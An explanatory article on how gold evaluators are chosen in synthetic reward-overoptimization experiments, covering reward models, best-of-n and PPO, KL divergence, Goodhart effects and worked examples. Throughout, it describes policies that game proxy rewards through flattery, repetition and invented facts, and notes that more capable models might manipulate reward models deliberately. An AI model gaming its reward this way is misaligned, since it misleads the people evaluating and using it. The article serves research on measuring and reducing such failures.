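# Choosing the gold evaluator in synthetic reward overoptimization experiments

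## What a gold evaluator does in an overoptimization experiment

Developers commonly train language models to raise a score that stands in for human approval. The score comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned from examples which responses people prefer. Because the reward model makes mistakes, a language model trained against it for long enough drifts toward responses that score well but that people dislike. Researchers call this reward overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while human approval stalls or falls.

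To study overoptimization, researchers need to measure how good a language model's outputs are, but collecting human ratings is slow and expensive. Many experiments therefore replace human raters with a fixed automatic evaluator, called the gold evaluator, or gold for short. Within the experiment, whatever it scores highly counts as good. The imperfect reward model that the language model trains against is called the proxy, and the language model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

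### Learning from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as the core problem of the field, with preference data as the substitute signal. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) uses a three-step procedure. People pick the better of two summaries of the same Reddit post. A reward model learns to predict their picks. Reinforcement learning then trains the summarizer to produce summaries that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same steps to a wide range of instructions to produce InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows requests.

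A reward model is a language model whose last layer gives a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, ties that number to people's choices:

$$P(y_a \text{ preferred to } y_b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b))}}$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the higher-scored response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so researchers can add a constant to every score without changing these probabilities, and they can choose the constant so that a convenient reference averages zero.

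Reward models predict human choices fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time and agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. This suggests that a reward model predicts a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would. But the test used fairly ordinary responses, so it doesn't show how well reward models predict choices between the unusual responses that optimization tends to produce.

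### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n, which samples $n$ responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay fixed, and a larger $n$ applies more optimization pressure. Reinforcement learning updates the weights step by step to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with PPO (proximal policy optimization) in this literature.

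Either way, the optimized policy moves away from where it started, and researchers measure how far with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a response that the optimized policy $\pi$ wrote, and compare its probability under $\pi$ with its probability under the starting policy $\pi_0$. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

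The KL divergence is zero when the policy hasn't changed, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. For best-of-n, the shortcut formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ gives 1.2 nats at $n=8$, 3.2 at $n=64$ and 5.2 at $n=512$. Most papers treat this formula as exact, but *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) more carefully gives it as an upper bound. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL term from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues did so partly to keep the policy from producing text too unlike the reward model's training data.

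The worry behind that penalty is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen with human labelers. They optimized policies to varying degrees against one reward model and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores ran opposite to people's judgments.

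### Why people are too costly as the measuring instrument

That experiment gave one curve for one reward model. Learning how the damage depends on the reward model's size or the amount of training data requires fitting a formula to many such curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) argues that using human labels for this is impractical because estimating a preference probability accurately takes many labels, the effects are small, and the fitting needs many measurements.

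Sampling error gives a rough estimate of how many human judgments an overoptimization curve needs. Suppose labelers compare a policy's responses with a baseline's, and the win rate (the share of prompts on which they prefer the policy's response) is near 50%. A standard error of one percentage point then requires 2,500 judgments, so a curve with ten points requires 25,000. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons in all, and their training set alone took thousands of labeler hours. That many comparisons would cover about two and a half curves, and differences of a point or two would still be hard to distinguish from noise. A reward model can score the same responses using only the compute needed to run it.

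### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The pipeline has five steps.

1. The gold is the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on their contractors' rankings. It stays fixed throughout.
2. The starting policy writes pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold scores both, and the response with the higher score always counts as the preferred one. This yields 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which 10% serve as a test set.
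3. Proxy reward models of various sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from the synthetic comparisons.
4. A policy, in most runs one with 1.2 billion parameters, undergoes optimization against a proxy, either through best-of-n or through PPO. Except in the runs that examine the KL penalty itself, the penalty is zero.
5. The gold scores the responses that come out. Gao and colleagues shift the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and express gold scores in units of their standard deviation.

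Human labels influence the proxy only through the gold evaluator, which also provides the final evaluation of the result.

One of the paper's samples gives the scores for a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy has 12 million parameters.

| n | Response with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
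| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Between $n=10$ and $n=100$, the proxy score almost quadruples while the gold score drops below zero, which is a small example of overoptimization. Scores for single prompts are noisy, as the later rows show, and clean trends appear only in averages over many prompts. The last row is also odd because the gold evaluator gave the pothole a higher score than the sponge, which is the usual answer to the riddle. The experiment therefore treats the pothole as the better response, and the table doesn't show that most people would disagree.

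The experiment measures the proxy–gold gap, which is the difference between proxy and gold scores on the same outputs. This is separate from the gold–intent gap, the difference between the gold's score and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main thing their setup leaves out.

### The two curves

Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the starting and the optimized policy. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score $R$ follows one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

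$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The bracket is the average gold score gained per unit of distance. For best-of-n, it starts at $\alpha$ and falls linearly with $d$, so the gold score follows a parabola. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the peak is at 4 nats, or roughly the best of 150 samples. In reinforcement learning, the bracket falls only with the logarithm of $d$, so the gold score declines more gradually after the peak. That formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds close to the origin. The proxy score keeps rising after the gold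 score peaks, roughly in proportion to $d$.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and the new points matched the formula's predictions.

Larger proxies did better, with $\beta$ shrinking smoothly as the proxy grew. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, no proxy did much better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that the policy stopped earlier on the same gold-score curve and the penalty did not raise the curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement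 learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so $d$ can compare two runs of one method but is poorly suited to comparing the two methods.

If the proxy score were just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise that happens to be high. The gold score would then rise by only a fraction of the proxy's gain, $\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})/(\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}))$. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, can slow the gold score's rise but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes responses outside the range the proxy learned from, where its rules of thumb no longer work. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding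 length long after it has stopped helping. They interpret the $\beta$ term mainly as this second effect, which is plausible but untested in the paper, since they found the formulas by trying different functional forms until one fitted.

### Labelling and scoring are separate jobs

In this pipeline, the gold evaluator labels the proxy's training data in step 2 and scores the optimized policy in step 5. Different evaluators could do these two jobs, and whether one or two are used changes what the proxy–gold gap means.

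When one gold both labels the proxy's training comparisons and grades the result, any gap between proxy and gold comes from imperfect learning. With unlimited data and capacity, the proxy would match the gold on every comparison. This makes the experiment clean, but it also means the proxy picks up the gold's quirks. If the gold overrates long answers, the proxy learns to overrate them too, and the gold then gives those answers high marks. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) keeps this design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold and up to 300,000 comparisons.

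Other studies train the proxy on existing preference data, which may come from people, and use the gold evaluator only for scoring. *APLOT* (2025) uses its proxies to pick the best of $n$ responses to each of 300 prompts, then treats the picks' average score from a separate 27-billion-parameter reward model as their true quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three proxies in a similar way. Of the three, the standard Bradley–Terry proxy gave its own picks the highest scores, but the gold evaluator gave those picks the lowest.

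When a proxy is trained on human labels and scored by a separate gold evaluator, a gap between the proxy and gold scores may well be due to overoptimization, but it can also arise because the gold evaluator disagrees with the labelers. Even a proxy that predicted the labelers perfectly would show a gap wherever they differ from the gold evaluator. A score from this design therefore combines the proxy's learning errors with disagreement between the labelers and the gold evaluator, and the gold score alone isn't enough to separate the two.

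### Three families of gold

There are three kinds of gold evaluator: reward models, LLM judges, and classifiers or programmatic scorers. A reward model, such as the one Gao and colleagues used, is a language model trained on comparisons to output a scalar score, and it is usually larger than the proxies. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score a response or pick the better of two. A classifier sorts responses into categories, while a programmatic scorer uses no learned preferences and runs tests, checks an answer against a key or computes a text metric.

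*Better Call Reward* (2026), for example, trains a model on legal questions against a proxy reward and uses the accuracy of its answers, checked against an answer key, as the true reward. During training, the proxy reward rose while the true reward stayed near zero. On 320 held-out questions, 141 answers changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right.

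## What a gold can detect, and how its scores are read

An answer key checks only answers, so it can show that a policy has begun to get legal questions wrong, but not that the explanations accompanying its answers have become misleading. Every gold evaluator has limits of this kind, and an experiment that relies on one gold can't reveal them.

### Two gaps, one of them measured

Write $P$ for the average proxy score of a set of responses, $G$ for their average gold score, and $I$ for the average score the responses would get if the score tracked exactly what people want. If all three use the same units, the proxy's total error splits into two parts:

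$$P - I = \underbrace{(P-G)}_{\text{proxy–gold gap}} + \underbrace{(G-I)}_{\text{gold–intent gap}}$$

The experiment records $P$ and $G$, so it measures the first gap directly. It never records $I$, so the curves would look the same whether the second gap was zero or very large.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a version of this for panels of AI judges. In its model, each judge's score is the response's true quality plus an error. Consider any property of responses that averages zero over the responses under study. Adding it to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error changes the true quality but leaves every score the same. The scores alone therefore can't reveal an error that all the judges share, and finding one takes outside evidence or an extra assumption about the errors. The same result applies to a proxy and a gold, treated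 as a panel of two judges.

The second gap is the main limitation of Gao and colleagues' study. They trace it to causes that range from labelers choosing a response that only appears to match their intent to philosophical questions about what a person's preferences are. They cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball. A gold trained on that feedback would give high scores to the same trick.

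They also warn that the synthetic setup might not transfer to real training, for instance because reward models may be substantially correlated. Their gold and proxies were all GPT-3 models with an added scalar output, so the models probably shared some mistakes. A shared mistake raises both scores, so it cancels out in $P-G$. If people don't make that mistake, the synthetic experiment understates how far a real policy would drift from what they want. Picking a gold from another model family may not solve this, since the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that judges' errors can transfer across families.

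The paper also states limits on how far its curves generalize. Gao and colleagues used one main set of instructions, though they saw similar-looking results on a web-browsing task. They compared only two policy sizes and didn't test repeated rounds of feedback. They also considered their policies too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves may break down for models that can.

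### A worked example

Suppose two independent properties describe each response: its quality $q$ and a feature $e$ that a policy can exploit, such as flattery. Each follows a standard normal distribution across the starting policy's responses to a prompt. The proxy scores a response as $q+e$, so it rewards flattery as much as quality. People's intent is $q-1.5e$, because flattery annoys them. Best-of-16 keeps the response with the highest proxy score.

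The proxy score has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt2\approx1.414$. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.766, which gives the chosen response an average proxy score of $1.766\times1.414=2.50$. Quality and flattery enter the proxy in the same way, so each averages half of that, or 1.249. Substituting these averages into the other scores gives a change of $1.249-1.5\times1.249=-0.62$ in intent and $1.249\,(1+b)$ in a gold of the form $q+be$.

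| Gold | Change in gold score | Proxy–gold gap | Gold–intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q+0.5e$ | +1.87 | 0.62 | 2.50 |
| $q$ (no term for flattery) | +1.25 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| $q-0.5e$ | +0.62 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| $q-1.5e$ (matches intent) | −0.62 | 3.12 | 0 |

The policy's responses are identical in all four rows, and the two gaps always add up to 3.12. These responses are worse than the ones the policy started with. The gold in the first row has half of the proxy's bias toward flattery and gives the smallest proxy–gold gap. A researcher using it would still conclude that optimization works well and that the proxy's scores are somewhat too high.

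The third row is perhaps more surprising. Its gold penalizes flattery, but the score still rises because the penalty is too small to cancel the quality gained with it. The score falls only when the penalty exceeds one point per unit of flattery. A gold can also be too strict. With $q-3e$ as the gold, the experiment would show a loss of 2.50, four times the real loss.

### What produces a rise and then a fall

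In this model, every score changes by a fixed multiple of the proxy's gain, 0.75 for the first gold and −0.25 for intent. Drawing more samples makes the changes larger but never reverses them, so the model can't produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues distinguish four shapes for the true score: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. The intent score in the worked example declines immediately.

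It does so because the proxy was poor from the start. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates positively with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior. The correlation between $q+e$ and $q-1.5e$ is −0.20, so the worked example's proxy doesn't meet that definition.

To get a rise followed by a fall, the relationship between $e$ and what people want has to change as $e$ grows. Suppose people hardly notice a little flattery but increasingly dislike larger amounts, so that intent is $q-0.5e^2$. (The formula also penalizes negative values of $e$, which could stand for rudeness.) Among responses with proxy score $p$, the feature $e$ has an average of $p/2$ and a variance of $1/2$, so $e^2$ averages $p^2/4+1/2$. Relative to the starting policy, intent then changes on average by

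$$\frac{p}{2}-\frac{p^2}{8}+\frac14 .$$

The first term dominates at low proxy scores and the second at high ones. Averaging over best-of-n selection gives the following changes, shown next to those for a gold with no $e$ term.

| n | Proxy score | Gold score ($q$) | Intent ($q-0.5e^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.18 | +1.09 | +0.66 |
| 64 | +3.31 | +1.66 | +0.48 |
| 1,000 | +4.58 | +2.29 | −0.12 |

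Intent peaks near $n=10$ and falls below its starting level by $n=1{,}000$, while the gold score rises throughout. This proxy correlates with intent at 0.58 under the starting policy, so it comfortably meets the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. This is a small example of extremal Goodhart.

The distribution of the proxy's error may matter as well as curvature. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a proxy equal to true utility plus an error. They prove that if the error is independent of utility and light-tailed (extreme values are very rare), and utility has no upper limit, stronger optimization raises utility without bound. If the error is independent but has a much heavier tail than utility, the gain eventually disappears, because the highest proxy scores go to responses with enormous errors, whose average utility is no better than the starting policy's.

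However, error that is independent of a response's utility can't push the average below the starting level, because a better response is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. The average can fall below that level only if the error depends on utility. In the first worked example, the proxy's error relative to intent is $2.5e$, which is largest where intent is lowest.

To look for heavy tails in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with one open reward model and found a roughly normal distribution. They infer that the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments probably came from dependence between error and utility, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Even subtle dependence can matter. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every level of utility but varies widely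 for middling responses and not at all for the rest. The gain in utility still vanishes under strong optimization, because a middling response with a large positive error is more common than an excellent response with the same total score.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results of this kind and orders them by how heavy the error's tail is compared with the goal's. As the error's tail gets relatively heavier, optimization goes from useful to useless to harmful. This makes choosing a gold difficult, because the gold's own error can have any of these shapes too. A gold that is accurate on ordinary responses may be wrong about the responses that determine whether the curve turns down.

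### When the gold also labels the training data

So far the proxy's taste for flattery has come from somewhere outside the gold. In Gao and colleagues' design it would come from the gold's own labels, and in the limit of perfect learning the proxy is identical to the gold. With best-of-16 and intent again at $q-1.5e$, the results are:

| Gold, and therefore proxy | Change in both scores | Change in intent |
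|---|---|---|
| $q+e$ | +2.50 | −0.62 |
| $q+0.5e$ | +1.97 | +0.39 |
| $q$ | +1.77 | +1.77 |

The proxy–gold gap is zero in every row. In the first row, the experiment would show perfect agreement and a large gain, but people would find the responses worse. A real proxy learns imperfectly, so a real experiment would show some gap, but that gap wouldn't include the inherited bias.

A gold with no term for flattery works well as a labeler, because a proxy that learns from it perfectly has no reason to favor flattery. It caused trouble earlier only as a scorer, when the proxy had learned to favor flattery from another source. This protection is only partial, because real proxies can pick up habits from chance patterns in a finite dataset even when the labels are clean.

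A recent experiment on creative writing shows how hard it can be to tell inherited preferences from real quality. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The model agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. It then served as the gold, relabeling further pairs to train smaller Qwen3 judges as proxies. Some proxies gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

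The reasoning judges agreed with the gold more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed test set, but policies trained against the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Verdict-only judges may hold up better under optimization, but the gold is itself a verdict-only Qwen3 model. Raychev and colleagues point out that it may share preferences with the verdict-only proxies that have nothing to do with good writing. They propose a test for this but haven't run it, so the ranking holds for this gold and may not hold for human readers.

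### What the form of the score can hide

Even a gold with the right preferences can fail to show a decline if its scores have an unsuitable form. Reward models give unbounded scores, and the shifting and rescaling that Gao and colleagues apply to them don't move the point at which the gold score peaks. The size of the proxy–gold gap is less certain than the position of the peak, because it depends on how the proxy's scale compares with the gold's. The training labels recorded which response had the higher gold score but not the gold's confidence, so the proxies' scores were miscalibrated. Gao and colleagues corrected this afterwards by rescaling the proxies to fit the gold's probabilities on held-out data.

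An advantage of unbounded scores is that their average reflects rare, severe failures. Suppose optimization improves 95 of 100 responses by 0.2 points each and makes the other five worse by 5 points each. The average score falls by 0.06, even though the win rate against the original responses would be 95%.

Bounded grades, such as the 1-to-5 scale that many LLM judges use, limit how much a disastrous response can lower the average. But once most responses receive a 5, the average has little room to rise, and a response that slips from excellent to good may keep its grade. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding a score removes heavy tails only by discarding information, which matters when people care about extreme outcomes. With a lenient judge, responses reach the top of the scale sooner. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of judges that evaluate code, describes a case in which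 the judge gave 4 out of 5 overall and the human reviewer gave 2, a gold–intent gap of half the scale's four-point range.

Win rates compress differences in gold score when they are close to 0% or 100%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a policy's lead over the baseline falls from 4 points to 3, its win rate falls only from 98.2% to 95.3%. If the lead falls from 1 point to 0, the win rate falls from 73% to 50%.

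The win rate also has sampling error. For a win rate $w$ measured on $N$ prompts, the usual 95% interval is $\pm1.96\sqrt{w(1-w)/N}$. The table uses 500 prompts and assumes the same lead on each. Its last column converts the interval back into points of lead.

| Lead over baseline | Win rate | 95% interval, in percentage points | Same interval, in points of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | ±4.4 | ±0.18 |
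| 1 | 73.1% | ±3.9 | ±0.20 |
| 3 | 95.3% | ±1.9 | ±0.41 |
| 4 | 98.2% | ±1.2 | ±0.66 |

The interval near 95% is less than half as wide as the one at 50%, so using ±4.4 points at every win rate would overstate the uncertainty near 95%. With two separate sets of 500 prompts, an experiment would detect the drop from 98.2% to 95.3% about three times in four. It would measure the size of the drop poorly, because each percentage point corresponds to a larger change in score at such high win rates. A stronger baseline helps by moving the win rate closer to 50%.

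Raychev and colleagues avoid a fixed baseline by computing Elo ratings from many comparisons between responses from different stages of training. They fit the proxy's ratings and the gold's ratings separately, so the two sets have no common scale. Equal ratings therefore don't show that the proxy and gold agree, and the difference between ratings doesn't measure the gap between proxy and gold.

The same gold scores can also give quite different impressions depending on how they are reported. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n selection by an ensemble of proxies with selection by a single proxy. In the runs with noisy training labels, the ensemble improved the final gold score by up to about 75%, but when they computed win rates from the same gold, it won on about 58% of prompts. Both figures are correct, but the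 percentage gain depends on where the zero of the scale lies, and the win rate doesn't measure how large each win is.

More data narrows a sampling interval but doesn't change the gold–intent gap. In a follow-up to their creative-writing study, Raychev and colleagues asked a larger Qwen3 judge to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training. It picked the verdict-only side 42 times, or 52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%, so either side could still have a clear advantage. Ten thousand pairs would have settled which side this second judge favors, but human readers might still favor the other.

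Random noise in the gold can also mislead a study that compares several proxies. Researchers often estimate each proxy's error by subtracting the gold score from the proxy score. Any noise in the gold score then enters every proxy's estimated error, so the proxies appear to share an error that actually comes from the gold. Afrin and Shihab prove that this false shared error is as large as the variance of the gold's noise, and that it can't be detected from the disagreement between the proxies.

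Pass-or-fail golds keep the least information about each response, but they can still detect overoptimization. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measures accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while best-of-n selects answers by a reward model's score. Accuracy rises and then falls as $n$ grows. This gold detects the decline because it checks correctness, and selection starts to favor wrong answers.

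A pass/fail gold can't detect faults that don't change its verdict. In the worked example, suppose a response passes if $q$ is above zero. Half of the starting policy's responses pass. Among responses with proxy score $p$, the chance of passing equals the share of starting responses that score below $p$, so the pass rate under best-of-n is exactly $n/(n+1)$. With 16 samples it rises from 50% to 94%, while intent falls by 0.62. The pass rate can then rise little further, and it would be just as high if people disliked flattery ten times as much.

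When a gold of any of these forms judges each prompt separately, it can't detect that a policy gives nearly the same response to every prompt. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories opened with the same line when the policy's gold rating peaked. A reader who didn't mind the line in one story would certainly object to it after ten. Detecting the repetition takes a measure computed over the whole set of responses.

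### What scoring costs

Scoring one response with a reward model takes little compute, but best-of-n experiments need a great many scores. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored all 12.5 million with both proxy and gold. Generation and scoring together took about 700 hours on A100 processors, or roughly 0.2 seconds per answer.

Instead of drawing a new set of answers for every value of $n$, they drew one pool of $N$ answers per prompt and sorted it by proxy score. The $i$-th answer from the bottom is the best of a random subset of size $n$ with probability $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$, and weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the whole curve. The estimate is least precise at the largest values of $n$, where a decline is most likely, because it depends on the fewest gold scores there. When $n=N$, it uses only one answer per prompt.

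An LLM judge usually takes more compute per response because it writes text. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that generative judges often produce several samples per answer, while a scorer that reads its result directly needs one pass through the model. Pairwise judging takes more still, because verdicts can depend on the order of the two responses and careful experimenters therefore run both orders. A judge that writes five opinions in each order produces ten texts for one comparison. Raychev and colleagues had their gold output only a verdict specifically to keep evaluation affordable.

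The proxy has to score every candidate to choose among them, but an expensive gold only needs to score the ones the proxy chooses. With 1,000 prompts and ten values of $n$, that is 10,000 gold scores instead of 12.5 million. The curve is noisier, though, because each point then uses only one response per prompt.

Programmatic scorers vary the most in how much computing they need. Comparing a final answer with a key takes almost none, while running a test suite takes as long as the program under test does. Writing the answer key or the tests usually takes more work than the scoring itself.

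Limited computing power also restricts which declines in gold score an experiment can find. Each additional nat of KL divergence in best-of-n requires about 2.7 times as many samples. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats, for lack of computing power. At the same rate, matching the 60,000 samples that Gao and colleagues drew would have taken about 3,400 GPU-hours and added only 1.6 nats. Up to 8.4 nats, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization difficult to observe in best-of-n unless they flipped a quarter of the proxy's training labels. A flat or rising gold curve may therefore mean only that the experiment ended before the gold score peaked.

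## Large reward models trained on human comparisons

Because a reward model learns from people's comparisons, there is some reason to treat its scores as a measure of human preferences. Gao and colleagues used the InstructGPT reward model as their gold, and other researchers later repeated the design with open models. Most kept the gold much larger than the proxies, as in the original.

### Why the gold is larger

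Coste and colleagues give the usual reason for the size difference. Human preferences are too complex for a neural network of limited size to capture, so a proxy in real training always represents them incompletely. In the synthetic version, a large gold model replaces those preferences, and a small proxy trained on it should fall short in a similar way.

The size difference does create proxy error, since Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies did better against the same gold. But overoptimization doesn't depend on it, because training on a finite set of comparisons is enough to leave a proxy with errors that a policy can exploit. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained separate reward models on two halves of the same human comparisons. They optimized policies against a model from one half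 and scored them with models from the other. The two scores agreed early in training and diverged later, including when both models had 52 billion parameters.

Making a gold model larger also does little to improve its accuracy on responses unlike its training data. More parameters let a model fit finer distinctions, but the training comparisons determine which distinctions it can learn. On a test set for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward models of Bai and colleagues reached 86% accuracy, compared with an average human score of 75% reported by another group. Yet the 52-billion-parameter model was confidently wrong about three comparisons. In all three, the better response admitted ignorance, while the worse one was polished and misleading.

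In the worst case, a person asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests Google. In the other, it claims to have searched the web and gives a fluent explanation, but wrongly says there are 270 electors. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win.) The reward models scored the second response much higher. Bai and colleagues suspect the reason is that researchers wrote it by hand, whereas the training comparisons contained only model-written responses. An optimized policy also produces responses unlike those in the training data, and optimization favors the ones that the reward model overrates.

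Accuracy also fell when Bai and colleagues considered only pairs where both responses scored high. They suggest that good responses are harder to tell apart, that the training data contains fewer of them, and that their scores are close together. If a gold evaluator has the same weakness, it is least reliable at high scores, where researchers look for the peak of the curve.

A mismatch can also occur with weak policies. Nearly all the comparisons in that study involved responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so the responses of much smaller policies tended to fall outside the reward models' training data. Bai and colleagues think this may explain some of the instability they saw when training small policies. Overoptimization experiments often use small policies to save computing power, and a gold reward model trained on a large model's responses could misjudge theirs.

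### Golds and proxies compared

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also used a larger reward model to evaluate policies, but they trained it and their proxies on the same human labels. The table compares their study with three others. The size ratio is the gold model's parameter count divided by the proxy's.

| Study | Gold | Proxies | Size ratio | Source of the proxies' labels | Main result |
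|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | AlpacaFarm reward model, 7B | Pythia, 7M to 1.3B | 5 to 1,000 | The gold, with 0% or 25% of labels flipped | Ensembles of proxies largely prevent overoptimization |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | T5-XXL, 11B | T5, 220M to 3B | 4 to 50 | People | Ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it |
| Aouad and colleagues | Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Qwen3, 0.6B to 4B | 18 to 117 | The gold, with or without noise | Peak gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons |
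| Bai and colleagues | Reward models from the other half of the data, 13M to 52B | 13M to 52B | Includes equal sizes | People | The two halves' scores diverge late in training |

Coste and colleagues took their gold reward model from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback. They tested three ways of combining the scores of five proxy reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. With best-of-n, the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty methods showed no overoptimization, even when a quarter of the labels were flipped, while averaging did overoptimize with the flipped labels. With PPO, these two methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single proxy needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

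In the sample responses, the policy trained with PPO against a single proxy was asked for the closest airport to Seattle. It named the right airport, then repeated that it was a major hub until the text ran out. Coste and colleagues describe such responses as scoring well on the proxy and poorly on the gold, so the gold score reflected the repetition. The lowest-score and penalty methods gave readable responses, and their policies matched or beat the single-proxy ones on average gold score. But their four responses put the airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away, and at most one of those distances can be right. This is only one prompt, but it suggests that a policy can get a high average gold score and still invent facts.

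### Two kinds of label noise

Annotators often disagree, and studies in which the gold evaluator supplies the labels imitate this by adding noise. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so an obvious comparison was as likely to be wrong as a close one. Aouad and colleagues sampled each label using the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the gold evaluator's scores. This reversed 33.6% of their 300,000 labels, but mostly in close comparisons. If one response scores five points higher, the other is labeled better 25% of the time under random flipping and 0.7% under Bradley–Terry sampling.

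Bradley–Terry sampling is probably closer to how people disagree, but neither method reproduces a bias that labelers share, such as a preference for confident answers. Random errors average out as researchers collect more comparisons, while a shared bias remains. Adding noise therefore makes the gold evaluator's scores harder for the proxy to learn without bringing them closer to what people want.

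### How many comparisons a proxy needs

Aouad and colleagues wanted to know how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Their theory treats the gold scores of possible responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $K$ be the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain in gold score then satisfies

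$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The limit from $K$ holds because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate much on the best responses. The limit from $M$ holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others. On average, about $2pM$ of those responses are relevant to a prompt, and the best of $m$ normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, further optimization can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

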